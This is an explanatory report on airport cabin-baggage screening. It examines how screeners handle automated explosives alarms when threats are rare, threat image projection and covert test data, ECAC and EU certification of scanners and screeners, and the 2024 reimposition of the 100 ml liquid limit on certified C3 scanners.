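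The closest thing to a workplace test comes from medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same breast scans in a working clinic, where about 1% of cases were cancers, and in a laboratory, where half were. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*). The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but the researchers point out in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the specialists believed the scans belonged to real patients. High stakes did not cancel out the effect of rarity there, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to at an airport.

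### What rarity does to a screener with an aid

The rarity of real bombs affects the alarms a screener sees as well as the images. Almost every alarm is false, and the screener almost never encounters a bomb that the machine has missed. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the machine missed a bomb once in every 96 images. If one bag in a million contains a bomb and the machine misses a quarter of them, a screener who views 250,000 bags a year will screen a bag with a missed bomb about once every 16 years. The screener will learn of the miss only by finding the bomb or hearing about it afterwards.

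So when threats are rare, screeners should be more likely to dismiss alarms and to trust the aid when it raises none. Very few experiments have tested this by changing how common targets are while people work with an aid. In one exception from 2012, Russell and Kunar used cues to show volunteers the location of rare and common targets. Correct cues helped people find rare targets, but they still missed more rare targets than common ones, and they missed more targets when a cue was absent or in the wrong place. The cues were simple prompts in a laboratory search task, and the volunteers were not screeners.

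Other studies keep the targets rare throughout and vary the aid. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, showed people breast scans with marks from detection software. In one condition the marks appeared at once, and in another they appeared only after the person had searched the image alone. People missed fewer cancers overall when the marks appeared after their own search, and they raised no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, they seldom did. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) also warns that people rely too heavily on marks shown from the start. *The message matters* (2024), which tested yes-or-no recommendations on rare cancers, reports that the wording of an aid's advice also has an effect.

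These results support the earlier suggestion that a scanner should wait a few seconds before showing its frame. They don't show how many correct explosives alarms a screener would dismiss if one bag in a million contained a bomb, rather than one in 24 as in the 2022 experiment.

Comparing the three experiments with professional screeners doesn't show whether screeners overrule more correct alarms when bombs are rarer, either. Screeners overruled the fewest correct alarms in the 2025 experiment, where 12% of images contained a bomb, and far more in the 2022 experiment, where 4.2% did. But the bombs in 2022 were also inside electronic devices and much harder to recognise, so prevalence may have had little to do with the difference.

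A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that rarity at a checkpoint makes screeners more reluctant by another half a standard deviation, about half of the shift in Wolfe's 2005 experiment. Assuming bell curves of equal width, the 2022 results would change like this:

| | Electronics out, as measured | Electronics out, after the shift | Electronics in, as measured | Electronics in, after the shift |
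|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms accepted | 58% | 38% | 46% | 27% |
| False alarms accepted | 13% | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Effect of a dismissal on the odds of a bomb | × 0.48 | × 0.65 | × 0.59 | × 0.75 |

The last row matters most for the dispute. As screeners become more reluctant to send bags for search, they dismiss almost every alarm, so a dismissal is weaker evidence that a bag is safe. On-screen resolution would then save a few more searches but let through many more bombs, and the bags screeners cleared would be nearly as likely to contain a bomb as before anyone looked at them.

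The shift could also go the other way, because missing a bomb has no consequences for a screener in a simulator but could be catastrophic at work. The breast clinic experiment suggests that the higher stakes don't outweigh the effect of targets being rare, but it involved no machine alarms.

### What threat image projection changes

Threat image projection (TIP) partly offsets the rarity of real threats. Projected threats appear in 1 to 4% of images, so screeners are less likely to conclude that there is never anything to find, and the immediate feedback gives them some reward for suspicion.

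Whether inserting targets makes people better searchers is less certain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested the same idea on breast scans and found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Two readers are a demanding baseline, though, because most checkpoints have only one person look at each image.

For a screener who works with explosives detection, it also matters whether the machine puts a frame around the projected bombs. The software analyses the scan of the real bag, so a projected bomb has no frame unless the manufacturer adds one. Suppose that 1.5% of images contain a projected bomb and that the machine raises false alarms on 9% of the rest:

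| How the system frames projected bombs | Framed images with a projected bomb | Unframed images with a projected bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| On 75% of them, like the real machine | 12% | 0.4% |
| Always | 14% | 0% |

In the first row, the only frames on images with projected bombs are false alarms on something else in the bag. A screener would see thousands of such images a year and wrongly conclude that frames have nothing to do with bombs, so TIP would train screeners to ignore the machine. In the last row, they would conclude, just as wrongly, that an image without a frame never contains a bomb. Only in the middle row would they learn roughly how far to trust the machine, although even there alarms are right far more often than they are with real bombs.

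Published TIP research contains little information about which of these designs airports use. Riz à Porta and colleagues took their 600 images from conventional single-view scanners, and the records that Buser analysed list each projected threat only as found or missed. An airport could easily find out from its supplier which design it has, and it should do so before using TIP results to judge how well screeners work with the machine.

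Riz à Porta and colleagues found that 65% of projections onto loose items in a tray had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, compared with 8% of projections onto bags. Among projections onto bags, flaws were less common in the more difficult images. The unrealistic images are therefore likely to be the easy ones, which helps explain why screeners at that airport found 88% of projected threats. An airport could measure detection more accurately by counting only projections onto bags.

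### Field data and simulator tests

Researchers often describe a study as realistic because professional screeners took part at an airport. But the 2022 experiment, for instance, tested working screeners during their working hours on simulated images. It captures their skill, not the queue, the passengers or the rarity of bombs. The available evidence looks like this:

| Evidence | Bags | Share of images with a threat | Machine alarms scored separately |
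|---|---|---|---|
| Three experiments on overruled alarms | Simulated | 4–12% (explosives only) | Yes |
| Buser's one-hour tests | Simulated | 12.5% or 50% | No |
| Four-month study of longer shifts | Real | About 2.4%, projected | No |
| Four years of TIP records | Real | 2.9%, projected | No |
| Covert tests at the same airport | Real | About one in 35,000 | No |

None of this evidence combines real bags with a separate count of machine alarms. CASRA's publication list includes four studies of how screeners work with automated explosives detection in cabin baggage, from 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025, and all four are simulator tests. No one seems to have published measurements of how screeners treat explosives alarms on real passengers' bags at a European airport.

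Field studies of other questions suggest that some simulator results hold at working checkpoints. In the four-month study, which covered about 250,000 real bags, screeners sent fewer bags to be searched the longer they sat at the screen. This resembles the growing reluctance Buser saw in the simulator when threats were rare. Buser also cites Meuter and Lacherez's analysis of TIP records from another airport. The hit rate there fell by two percentage points during sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners viewed more than 5.4 images a minute. A two-point effect would be easy to miss in an experiment with 100 people.

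Over the four months of the study, screeners unexpectedly found more of the projected threats, rejected more bags and took longer over each image. They had become more suspicious, perhaps because they knew that researchers were watching or because the season changed what passengers packed. Researchers running a short trial at a checkpoint could easily mistake a drift like this for the effect of a new rule on alarms.

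The screener's location may also matter. Many airports now send images to a separate room, away from the noise and the passengers. A simulator resembles that room more than a checkpoint lane, so its results should transfer better to remote screening. The four-month study can't test this because both of its groups worked remotely. CASRA lists a 2024 direct comparison of remote and local screening, but it covers the work environment rather than machine alarms. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports claims made for remote-screening pilot programs in Brussels and Bristol, but these are weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

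### Covert tests at a European airport

The best public field data come from one unnamed European airport. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,206,076 projected threats seen by 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019, together with 1,194 covert tests that used real prohibited items or inert bombs. The analysis included only tests at the X-ray position.

Screeners found 79.5% of the items in covert tests. Those whose hit rate on threat image projection (TIP) was one standard deviation above average had about 48% better odds of passing a test, so their pass rate would be about 85% rather than 80%. This is the first published evidence that TIP hit rates are related to finding real objects. But the TIP hit rate was higher than the covert-test rate, so it is more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many threats they would stop.

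Even for comparing screeners, TIP needs a lot of data. To separate good screeners from poor ones with a reliability of 0.7 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), the airport needed 92 projected threats per screener in the first half-year and 205 in the last. Hit rates had risen over the four years, which left less room for differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues think screeners had probably become familiar with the images. If so, TIP was increasingly measuring memory, as one would expect with a fixed image library.

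A covert-test result depends heavily on how difficult the tests are. The airport's quality team rated each test for difficulty, and the published model implies these pass rates for a screener with an average TIP score at one of the checkpoints:

| Rated difficulty | Guns found | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 81% | 83% |
| 2 | 60% | 62% |
| 3 (hardest) | 35% | 38% |

The same screeners could therefore pass 80% or 40% of tests, depending on what the testers packed. The ratings may exaggerate the gap, because the team reviewed each test's difficulty again afterward, and a test the screener failed can easily look harder in hindsight.

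Still, an overall pass rate of almost 80% shows that detection doesn't collapse at a real checkpoint as it did for the rarest items in the phone game. That rate is close to the 79 to 88% of complete bombs that screeners found in the 2020 simulator experiment. TIP probably helped, because it showed screeners threats all day even though covert tests were very rare.

These tests can't show how screeners dealt with alarms, because the published analysis does not include whether the machine raised one. The airport recorded whether the screener found the item, the type of item, the checkpoint and the type of X-ray machine.

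### Covert tests in the United States

American results look far worse. Live Science reports that officers failed to stop 95% of dangerous items in a covert test in 2015. Press reports at the time put the result at 3 passes in 70 tests. With so few tests, the underlying pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12%, which is poor even at the upper end.

The published total doesn't separate items in bags from items on the body, or mistakes at the screen from mistakes in a search, so it can't be read as the hit rate of people looking at X-ray images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* nevertheless cites 95% as a miss rate for baggage screeners, next to a figure of 30% for radiologists.

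The testers were also looking for weaknesses rather than measuring average performance, so a low pass rate may reflect good testers as well as poor screening. The gap between 5% in the United States and almost 80% at the European airport is very weak evidence of which country's screeners are better.

### A covert test that separates the machine from the screener

A single pass rate can't settle who should decide about an alarm, because very different faults produce the same number. The pass rate under on-screen resolution is the combined hit rate from the earlier formula, multiplied by the chance $r$ that a search finds a bomb in a bag sent to it:

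$$P = r\,[\,aH + u(1-H)\,].$$

Here are three imaginary checkpoints that each stop about 40% of test bombs. At all three, screeners find 10% of the unflagged bombs ($u$):

| Main fault | Machine's hit rate ($H$) | Correct alarms accepted ($a$) | Bombs found in the search ($r$) | Pass rate now | Pass rate with an automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners dismiss correct alarms | 75% | 50% | 100% | 40% | 78% |
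| Officers miss bombs in the search | 75% | 100% | 52% | 40% | 40% |
| The machine misses bombs | 33% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |

An automated decision would almost double the pass rate at the first checkpoint but would not change it at the other two, which need better searches or a better scanner. A manager who saw only the 40% pass rate could not tell which kind of checkpoint it came from.

To test whether simulator results hold at a working checkpoint, testers would have to record whether the machine raised an alarm on each test bomb, what the screener decided, and whether the search found the bomb. The scanner already produces the alarm data, and the checkpoint's logs could supply the screener's decisions. The test bomb has to be a physical object containing a material that the scanner treats as explosive, so that the scanner itself generates any alarm. This is the advantage over threat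 image projection (TIP), in which any alarm on the bomb is only drawn onto the image.

About 385 tests in which the machine correctly alarms would be enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of correct alarms that screeners overrule. If the machine detects 75% of bombs, that means roughly 510 tests with bombs. The European airport's data contain about 300 covert tests a year, but these cover all kinds of item, so one airport would need several years to run enough tests with bombs. Ten airports would need 51 tests each. The 125 or so tests without an alarm would also give a first estimate, to within about nine percentage points, of $u$, the number on which alarm-only viewing depends.

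In Europe, the tests would have to use older scanners without APIDS, because screeners are no longer allowed to clear explosives alarms on newer ones. Airports could compare shifts under the two arrangements, as in the trial with projected bombs suggested earlier, but assign the shifts at random. Physical test bombs would also show whether officers at the search table miss more when they have more bags to open.

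A government could publish only the share of correct alarms that screeners dismissed and the share of false alarms they cleared, while keeping $H$ and the test items classified. The dispute over on-screen resolution depends on these two numbers, and publishing them would reveal nothing about what the scanner can detect.

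## What certification tests and whether it covers the screener

Governments test scanners before airports install them. The automated decision and alarm-only viewing depend heavily on those tests because both leave more of the decision to the machine.

### From a manufacturer's request to the public list

European states share this testing through ECAC's Common Evaluation Process (CEP), which began in August 2009. *ECAC Common Evaluation Process of Security Equipment* (Peral Pecharromán, 2014) reports that before the CEP, each national laboratory had its own method, some countries had no laboratory, and manufacturers found the arrangement complicated and costly. The CEP introduced a single list of threats and a common test method for each category of equipment.

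In its answers to frequently asked questions, ECAC (2025) sets out the current steps:

1. The manufacturer sends ECAC a request form that names the hardware, detection software, trays and CONOPS.
2. A management group of national authorities, which normally considers requests in March, June and October, assigns the test to one of seven test centres. It rotates the work among them to keep the process impartial.
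3. The manufacturer trains the centre's staff to use the equipment under its CONOPS. It may not be present during the test itself.
4. The centre runs a short version of the test to see whether the full one is worth the expense. If so, it carries out the main statistical test and then some exploratory measurements.
5. The centre tells the manufacturer the provisional results orally, using codes instead of the names of the threats. It hands over nothing in writing.
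6. Members of the management group have at least 15 days to review the draft reports. At least six must endorse them, including three from authorities whose test centres take part.
7. If the equipment passes, ECAC sends the reports to its 44 member states and the European Commission, and adds the equipment to its public list. If it fails, ECAC tells the manufacturer only the outcome.

A manufacturer that has changed only the detection software can ask for a simulator re-test, in which the new software analyses raw data recorded during an earlier full test of the same hardware. The re-test is quick and makes two versions easy to compare. But a manufacturer that keeps submitting new versions could end up with software that works better on those recordings than on passengers' bags.

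The public list also leaves out failures. Suppose a slightly substandard product has a one-in-five chance of passing. If a manufacturer submitted three such products and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly half ($1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$). The management group reviews the reports and could notice a pattern of failures, but airports that rely on the list could not.

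Test centres are also short of capacity. ECAC (2025) told manufacturers in October 2025 that it was working on the problem and had made an exception that spring by recognising outside test results for C3 scanners. The shortage may also be affecting the law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (European Commission, 2026) postponed a deadline for upgrading trace detectors by at least a year because the laboratories had not finished testing the new software.

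### What suppliers mean by "ECAC certified"

ECAC says it does not certify equipment that meets a standard. Each member state decides whether to certify or approve the equipment, as ECAC repeats in a note below its equipment lists.

Suppliers use the word "certification" anyway. Smiths Detection announced in April 2026 that it had "secured ECAC certification" for its APIDS software. ASDNews' *Leidos Explosive Trace Detection System Achieves Latest EU Security Standard* (2025) reports a "certification" for a trace detector made by the American company Leidos. Even the British government, which approves equipment itself, is imprecise about this. The update history of the Department for Transport's list for checked baggage, *Explosive detection systems (EDS) for aviation security*, refers to the "latest ECAC approvals".

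In the EU, the suppliers' wording is only slightly exaggerated. Since October 2020, airports may install new explosives scanners only if the scanners have the EU Stamp, the European Commission's mark of approval, or are waiting for it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/111* (2020) makes equipment that passes ECAC's tests automatically eligible for the stamp. The equipment immediately receives "EU Stamp pending" status, which allows airports to install and use it. The Commission extended the requirement to APIDS software in 2023.

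The EU Stamp is valid in every EU country, but a government may apply stricter requirements or run its own approval scheme. It must notify the Commission, and equipment it approves this way gets no EU Stamp. The Netherlands presumably used this route to approve APIDS software more than a year before any appeared on ECAC's list.

The European Commission can also suspend or withdraw a stamp. If it suspends one, airports may not install more of that equipment and must add other safeguards to what they already have. If it withdraws one, they must stop using the equipment. Test results have no expiry date, and ECAC keeps equipment on its list until the standard becomes obsolete. Equipment can still be restricted after it passes. In 2024, the Commission reimposed liquid limits on scanners that had already passed.

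Britain has its own lists of approved equipment. According to the Department for Transport's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* (2013), which it still updates, testing takes place in the UK and at European centres that ECAC recognises. Conventional X-ray machines need no specific approval because the screener does all the detecting, so British approval of cabin baggage scanners covers only those with automated detection.

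### What a pass covers

A pass applies to one configuration of a scanner. Analogic's ConneCT, a CT scanner, has 11 entries in ECAC's July 2026 list. Three date from the same day in February 2021 and meet standard C3, but each combines a different version of the detection software with a different tray. The tray goes through the scanner with the bag, so a change in its plastic or shape can affect what the software measures. The European Commission requires airports to install the hardware and software versions listed in its database of approved equipment.

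The detection requirements are secret. The Commission keeps them in Decision C(2015) 8005, and national authorities show them to manufacturers that need to know. One of the few public requirements is that explosives detection must work whatever the shape, position or orientation of the material.

Even less is public about the three APIDS standards, whose contents are in the same secret decision. The test request form from ECAC (2023) offers only Standard 1, which manufacturers can combine with the unpacking rules for C1, C2 or C3. Those rules cover what passengers take out of their bags and are unrelated to the three APIDS standards. The public rules don't specify whether Standards 2 and 3 require higher hit rates, fewer false alarms or detection of more kinds of item.

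The published law lets APIDS software replace the screener's look at an image, as in alarm-only viewing, but doesn't specify which standard the software must meet. People outside the system can't tell whether Standard 1 is strict enough for this or suits only software that assists a screener who still sees every image.

The CONOPS might specify who does what, because European law requires test centres to evaluate equipment under that document and airports to follow it. But the lists give only the documents' titles and reference numbers. Smiths Detection's entry for its APIDS software has the same CONOPS number as an entry for one of its older explosives scanners from 2018. The company may have revised the document since, but if not, it is unlikely to contain much about alarm-only viewing.

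For cabin baggage scanners, the debriefing covers hit rates and the false-alarm rate on harmless items in the laboratory. It also includes a pass or fail on the IQT, presumably an image quality test. If so, that seems to be the only part concerned with what the screener sees. The exploratory measurements are meant to indicate how equipment might perform in operation, but the only one ECAC names for these scanners is belt speed, which the centre takes from the CONOPS rather than measuring.

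### How Europe certifies screeners

Screeners have a separate certificate. New rules have applied since 1 January 2026 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), which amends Chapter 11 of the EU's aviation security rules. After training, a new screener has to pass three tests:

- a theory test or an interview with a panel
- a practical test of the job
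- a standardised image-interpretation test, for anyone who operates X-ray or explosives detection equipment

Recertification repeats the theory and image tests. An evaluation of the screener's performance at work can replace the practical test. A screener who doesn't complete recertification within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, loses the right to do the job.

The regulation is meant to keep employers from marking their own staff. A training institute that certifies screeners for the government must be independent of the companies that employ them and of the instructors who train them. But a certified instructor may give the practical test if the authority approves its content and evaluates the results. Someone other than the authority may also evaluate performance at work, and an airport that is short of staff has a reason to be generous in that evaluation.

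"Standardised" means standardised within each country, so a screener who passes in one might fail in another. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) still reports room for improvement in how member states standardise X-ray operator certification. That finding comes from 2025 inspections, before the new rules applied, so it doesn't show whether the rules have helped.

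The image test must include images of varying difficulty and cover every category of prohibited item relevant to the job. The published rules don't mention alarms. A country could put alarm frames on some of the test images, but a screener could also qualify without seeing any and then have to judge every working day whether alarms are correct.

If a machine finds 75% of bombs and a screener finds 80% unaided, the two together would find 95% ($1 - 0.25 \times 0.20$) only if the screener accepted every correct alarm and was as good at finding the bombs the machine misses as at finding any others. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners dismissed so many correct alarms that the combined hit rate was well below the machine's own.

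### Whether any regulator tests the two together

The clearest official argument for testing the screener and machine together comes from the US National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999), which examined checked-baggage scanners when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still responsible for certifying them. The report identified the FAA's practice of certifying only the equipment as the most serious human-factors problem. In service, the operator and machine together sometimes performed much worse than the machine alone.

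The National Research Council recommended that the FAA also make sure operators could use each system at a specified hit rate, false-alarm rate and speed. It said operators who had to resolve alarms should first show that they could recognise threats and clear harmless items. It also suggested that the FAA consider certifying individual operators, as it does pilots, partly in the hope of reducing staff turnover, which exceeded 100% a year in many places.

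The Council described a machine's laboratory performance as an upper bound on the performance of the whole system. This holds where operators see only the bags that set off an alarm, as in American checked baggage, because they can dismiss a correct alarm but can hardly ever find a bomb the machine missed. Screeners who look at every image can exceed that bound. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, they found more complete bombs than the machine flagged. A laboratory result can therefore underestimate or overestimate a checkpoint's performance, which strengthens the case for testing the machine and screener together.

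There is little public evidence that American regulators made the recommendation a condition of approving equipment. Their covert tests involve the scanner, the screener and the search officer together, but only once the equipment is in service.

The TSA looks at whole checkpoints when it decides whether to trust another country's screening. Its One Stop Security pilot would let passengers from selected foreign airports skip a second screening on arrival. A paper for ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, lists continuous on-site assessment, including joint covert tests, among the pilot's conditions. So American officials can make approval depend on how screeners and machines perform together, at least for a foreign airport.

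The United States has also joined the European process, with the TSA as an "Associated Authority", under an agreement of 9 June 2025 announced in ECAC's *Signature of Memorandum of Understanding with the US authorities* (2025). At the TSA's first meeting nine days later, the other members welcomed the extra testing capacity, according to ECAC's *CEP Management Group welcomes US Transportation Security Administration* (2025). Both sides extended the agreement in May 2026 (ECAC, 2026). The agreement aims to harmonise equipment standards and test methods, which should save manufacturers some duplicate testing, but it doesn't cover the screener.

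The EU comes close to requiring a joint test of the machine and the screener. Its rules require equipment used in combination to meet the standards "both used separately and combined as a system". Since 2025 they have also required an acceptance test when an airport installs a scanner, followed by routine tests often enough to catch a fault reasonably quickly. However, these requirements all concern the machines rather than the screener.

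Inspectors do test people at airports. A 2025 text from the Council of the European Union defines an "overt test" as an announced exercise with screeners. The European Commission found that some countries it inspected in 2025 had not carried out enough tests in every required area. It also puts airports' compliance with the rules at around 80%, which is not a measure of how many threats they find. The Commission can suspend a scanner's EU Stamp only when the equipment itself appears to fall short, so it isn't clear that poor results from a screener and scanner together would lead to a suspension.

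In Britain, the Department for Transport approves explosives scanners and controls the image libraries for threat image projection. It is therefore already involved in testing both the machine and the screener, but it covers them separately in its public lists.

### Why regulators test machines alone

A machine produces much the same result for the same bag every time, while screeners differ from one another and from day to day. Suppose the share of correct alarms that screeners accept has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between individuals. If a laboratory tested two scanners with 20 different screeners each, the measured difference between the scanners would have a standard error of about six points from the choice of screeners alone. A manufacturer could fail because a more sceptical group tested its scanner. Using the same screeners for both scanners would help, but not if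 the tests took place in different countries years apart.

A pass on ECAC's list also has to be useful in 44 countries with different training, staffing and rules about alarms. Testing the machine together with Dutch screeners might not predict how well it would work with Portuguese ones. And it would be hard to hold a manufacturer responsible for an airport's poor training. These are good reasons to keep the machine test, and no one seriously proposes abolishing it.

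These reasons do less to justify testing only the machine, because such a test can favour the wrong scanner. A regulator that required a 75% hit rate would pass the sensitive machine from the 2020 experiment and fail the cautious one, even though screeners who judge alarms on screen could have stopped as much bare explosive with the cautious one.

A joint requirement would also reveal a bad rule about who decides. If the law required a combined hit rate of 80% and screeners accepted only 60% of correct alarms, even a perfect scanner would reach only 60% under on-screen resolution. The regulator would then have to change the procedure or the training instead of waiting for better technology.

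Europe has made part of this change for explosives by requiring another screening method after every alarm on new scanners. The screener's judgement of those alarms no longer affects the result, so the lack of a joint test matters less. The lack of a joint test matters more than it used to for guns and knives, because screeners may clear APIDS alarms on screen. A secret standard covers the software's hit rate, but no published European standard covers the share of its correct alarms that screeners accept.

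### What a combined test would have to measure

The quantities depend on who makes the decision:

| What to measure | On-screen resolution | Automated decision, all images viewed | Alarm-only viewing in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's hit and false-alarm rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct and false explosives alarms that screeners accept | Yes | No | No |
| Correct and false APIDS alarms that screeners accept | If installed | If installed | Yes |
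| Threats and harmless bags that screeners flag without an alarm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threats found in the search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bags per hour, including searches | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The regulator would need separate results for bare explosive, complete bombs, guns and knives, because an average could hide poor performance on whichever is hardest to see. Some images with guns or knives should also have an explosives alarm on another item, to measure how much a frame around the wrong item distracts screeners from the weapon.

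The machine's part of the test could stay as repeatable as it is now. Test centres already run new software on recorded scans in simulator re-tests. They could use the same recordings to produce images marked with the scanner's real alarms, and show them to a panel of certified screeners from several countries. If 40 screeners each judged 25 correct alarms, and their acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the centre could estimate the average acceptance rate for that set of images to within about six percentage points.

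The rarity of real bombs would be the hardest thing to reproduce. If one image in 20 contained one of those 25 threats, each screener would have to view 500 images, which takes about two hours at 15 seconds each. At one in 100, it would take more than ten hours, and real bombs are far rarer than that. Search officers would need real bags to open, which recordings can't provide. At least one ECAC method already includes testing outside the laboratory, since explosive vapour detectors are partly tested at an air cargo facility.

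A joint result would also need an expiry date, because screeners change even when the hardware and software do not. Some leave and are replaced, and those who remain may learn to distrust a machine that gives many false alarms.

The cheapest first step would be to add realistic alarm frames to some images in the recertification test that European screeners already take. Each country would then learn what share of correct alarms and what share of false alarms its screeners accept. Screeners who know they are being tested would probably accept more alarms than they do at work, so if they still dismissed many correct ones, the authorities would have good reason to worry.

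## The liquid limits reimposed on certified scanners in 2024

Before 2024, an airport with C3 scanners could let passengers take liquids through security in containers of any size and leave them in their bags. Other checkpoints kept the limit of 100 ml per container, which dates from 2006, when the authorities foiled a plot to use liquid explosives on aircraft. Then tests showed that C3 scanners did not respond to larger amounts of liquid as they should, and regulators in Britain and the EU brought the 100 ml limit back. All these scanners had passed ECAC's laboratory tests, some six years earlier.

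### From one scanner to all of them

On 23 April 2024, in the first public step, the European Commission's *Decisión (UE) 2024/1177 de la Comisión* (2024) suspended the EU Stamp of a single configuration, Smiths Detection's HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX with detection algorithm 20-50-00. The Commission had received technical information showing that the configuration did not meet the performance requirements for liquids, aerosols and gels in bags. Airports could keep using their existing units, but only for containers of up to 330 ml. ECAC had listed the configuration as meeting C3 since February 2021, so airports had relied on the approval for up to three years.

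In June, Britain's Department for Transport restored the 100 ml limit, saying the equipment needed further improvements (Passenger Terminal Today, *EC reinstates liquid rules for airports*). Six airports had to bring the limit back that summer (Business Travel News Europe, *EU airports told to restore 100ml hand luggage rule*). They were London City, Aberdeen, Leeds Bradford, Newcastle, Southend and Teesside (Voyages d'Affaires, *The European Union again limits the use of liquid containers at airports*). Heathrow, Gatwick, Stansted and Manchester had until summer 2025 to install their scanners, so most British passengers probably noticed no change.

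On 29 July, the Commission extended the 100 ml limit, effective 1 September, to every C3 configuration that had received an EU Stamp or "EU Stamp pending" status before 1 August 2024. The Commission's stated reason, in the preamble to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024), is that the approved configurations "need to be revised in order to improve their performance".

The Commission repealed its April decision on the same day because the general limit replaced it, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonsbeslutning (EU) 2024/2109* (2024), a Norwegian government note. The Smiths Detection scanner therefore regained its approval with the same software, but with a stricter limit on liquid containers.

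ECAC's list has 39 C3 entries from before August 2024, from seven manufacturers. Analogic and Rapiscan sell closely related scanners, but the others presumably developed their detection software separately. Since the products of all seven need revising after passing the same test, the problem is more likely to be the test than mistakes by individual manufacturers.

### What the regulators explained and what they kept secret

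The fullest public explanation is in ICAO's *Developments in LAGs Screening Technology and Policy* (2025), a March 2025 paper by the British and American members of an international aviation security panel. ("LAGs" are liquids, aerosols and gels.) Tests in 2024 had indicated that the algorithms then in use "did not display the expected response when challenged with higher volume liquids". This presumably means that the scanners failed to raise some alarms, because the paper describes a potential risk to aviation, and extra false alarms would have been only a nuisance.

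Neither the Commission nor Britain published hit rates, the liquids and volumes tested, or separate results for each manufacturer, understandably, since those details could help an attacker. They also haven't said who first noticed the problem, or whether the original certification tests included any large containers. Knowing whether they did would be of little use to an attacker, but it matters a lot to anyone deciding how far to trust a certificate.

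The procedure that ECAC later used to approve revised software covers an "External Testing Methodology" for C3 and has "Higher Volumes" in its title. ECAC still judged the software against the C3 standard and referred to the same secret Commission decision for the requirements. If only the test method changed, the old method probably didn't examine large containers thoroughly enough. But the Commission can amend the secret decision without publishing the changes, so it may have tightened the requirements too.

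The choice of 100 ml is also hard to explain from the public evidence. In April, the Commission had allowed containers of up to 330 ml on the one scanner it had found substandard. Gulf Today's *European airports reimpose 100ml limit on liquid items in hand baggage* (2024) reported that ECAC had doubted the software's reliability above 330 ml in a technical report. On that evidence, a 330 ml limit for all scanners would have been enough. Later tests may have revealed problems with smaller containers, or the Commission may have wanted a margin of safety and a limit that passengers already knew. Britain had also just gone back to 100 ml, and the Commission said it was acting in line with its international partners.

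The Commission called the limit a "precautionary measure" that addressed "a temporary technical issue" and not a new threat. "Precautionary" fairly describes extending the limit from one scanner to all of them, if the evidence about the others was weaker. It fits the Smiths Detection scanner less well, since the Commission had already found that it did not meet the requirements. "Temporary" was optimistic, because the limit was still in force for most C3 entries on ECAC's list in July 2026.

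### The airports' objections

ACI Europe, which represents over 600 airports, said its members would comply but objected strongly to the decision. According to its *Changes to EU regulation restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners* (2024), a C3 scanner costs on average eight times as much as the conventional X-ray machine it replaces, and four times as much to maintain. Airports in Germany, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands, Sweden and elsewhere had bought these scanners when the EU's approval had no restriction. ACI Europe warned that the limit would slow the lanes, require extra staff and remove the scanners' main benefit for passengers.

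The association somewhat overstated the loss. The regulation left the rest of the C3 procedure in place, so passengers could still leave laptops and small bottles in their bags, which saves a lot of time at the belt. Confusion was probably the bigger problem. Airports had one month to inform passengers, set up collection points for liquids and find staff to explain the rule.

ACI Europe also complained that there was no timeline or process for lifting the limit. There was no timeline, but there was a vague process. The Commission could remove the limit once ECAC's test reports showed that a revised configuration met the standard.

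The regulation also lets the Commission grant an EU Stamp to equipment that a government has approved under its own national scheme, if the government submits evidence that the equipment meets the standard. Such equipment used to get no stamp. When the Commission suspends a stamp, it may now let airports keep installing the same equipment, as long as they apply the same extra safeguards to new units as to existing ones.

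Olivier Jankovec, ACI Europe's director general, said the decision raised doubts about how far the industry could trust the EU's certification system. Airports that have paid eight times the old price for a scanner want its approval to last, but passengers want the regulator to restrict it as soon as it proves unreliable. The Commission put passengers first, at considerable cost to the airports that had bought early, and its willingness to do so is a reason to trust the system more.

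### The repair

The solution for the Smiths Detection scanner was a new algorithm, 20-71-00, on the same hardware. ECAC approved it by an unusual route. On 31 March 2025, its security managers endorsed an exceptional procedure for recognising test results from outside the Common Evaluation Process. A letter from ECAC to Smiths Detection sets out what happened next:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
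| 25 June | Smiths Detection asks ECAC to recognise the outside results |
| 18 July | Britain submits the test reports on behalf of itself, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States |
| 25 July | ECAC recognises the new algorithm for containers of up to 2 litres |

Those six countries also make up the Technology Alignment Group, an informal body. According to the British and American paper, the group was working on joint tests and a common test method for liquids. The outside results probably came from that work.

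ECAC's members took a week to review the reports, although they normally have at least 15 days. The countries with test centres already knew the results, and Britain had approved the equipment in April, so the review was less hasty than it sounds. But the countries with test centres were also judging their own work, and the six of them alone were enough to meet ECAC's usual minimum for endorsing a report.

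The new approval sets a maximum of 2 litres per container, whereas the original had no limit. In the letter, ECAC's programme manager called the preceding months a "difficult period" and wrote that the lessons from them would influence how the evaluation process develops, but did not say what those lessons were. ECAC's *Review of key security achievements in 2025 and priorities for 2026* confirms that its members have been discussing changes to the process.

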